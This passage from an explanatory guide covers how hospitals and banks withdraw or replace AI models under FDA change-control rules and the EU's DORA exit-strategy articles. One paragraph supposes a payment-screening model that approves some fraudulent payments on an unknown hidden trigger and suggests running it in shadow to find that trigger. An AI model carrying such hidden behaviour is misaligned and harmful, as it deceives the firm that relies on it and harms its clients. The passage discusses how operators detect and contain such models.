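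The operator's software should not choose a stopgap by itself. Some programs automatically send requests to the next model on a list when the first is unavailable. Like automatic rollback, this could return S to service, so the hospital should remove S from any such list and approve every model that remains on it.

When a withdrawn model comes back, the hospital should repeat the monthly equality test before the model ranks messages again.

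### American rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Some software that only supports a clinician's decision is exempt, so whether the FDA regulates a message sorter depends on what it does and how staff use it.

If the sorter is a device, its manufacturer generally needs new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For many moderate-risk devices, this means submitting a 510(k). The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers.

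Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, provides a faster route for changes that the manufacturer planned in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

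1. A description of each planned change, specific enough for the manufacturer to test it.
2. A protocol for making the change. It covers the data, any retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

The pass marks serve the same purpose as the non-inferiority margin δ. The plan must also keep the device within its intended use. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain R on new messages that doctors had labelled, and release the retrained version only if it missed no more urgent messages than before.

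Replacing S with another company's model is harder to plan this way, because the manufacturer would have to describe a model that it may not have chosen yet or that may not exist. The replacement would probably need a new submission, although a plan that named a particular second model and the tests for it might have a chance. An operator that wants a quick replacement should therefore look for a second device that already has clearance.

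The law also allows the FDA to authorise a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without the planned changes. A manufacturer that already suspects that S ranks urgent messages too low therefore cannot use a new plan as permission to repair it later.

A hospital can stop using S much faster than it can replace it, because it doesn't need the FDA's permission to stop. It could withdraw S in a day, then use its fallback for months while it waits for a cleared replacement. If the manufacturer corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to report this to the FDA within ten working days.

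### European rules for finance

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers digital services in general, which normally includes an AI model that a bank uses through a supplier. Its strictest requirements apply to services that support a "critical or important function", such as approving payments.

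Article 28 requires a firm to have an exit strategy for each such service. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties, or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house.

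This corresponds to the workload requirement, because a replacement that kept the service running but made it noticeably worse would not satisfy the article. DORA does not specify how much quality a service can lose, so each firm has to decide. The article also does not set a test for hidden behaviour in the replacement.

Article 30 requires the contract to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves elsewhere. The length must suit the complexity of the service. Such a clause would have helped a bank in a dispute like the Pentagon's, but a supplier could not honour it if a government ordered the model switched off, as in June. The firm also needs contingency measures that work without the supplier.

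A transition period is less useful if the bank suspects the model itself. Suppose a model that screens payments has begun to approve some fraudulent ones, and nobody knows what they have in common. The supplier could keep the model available for six months, but the bank would not want to rely on it. The bank could have people review approvals above a certain amount, or it could let another system make the decisions and run the suspect model in shadow to look for the trigger.

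Article 29 of DORA also requires a firm to assess, before signing a contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies heavily on that supplier or others closely connected to it. If the supplier can pass critical work to subcontractors, the firm has to consider whether it could still monitor that work. This matters for AI because a bank may buy fraud-detection software from one company without knowing which company's model the software uses.

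DORA does not cover the hospital, but the hospital could do the same by writing a transition period into its contract and rehearsing its exit plan once a year. The rehearsal should cover both an orderly move and a sudden loss of the model, because staff would have no time to prepare if the model were withdrawn without notice.
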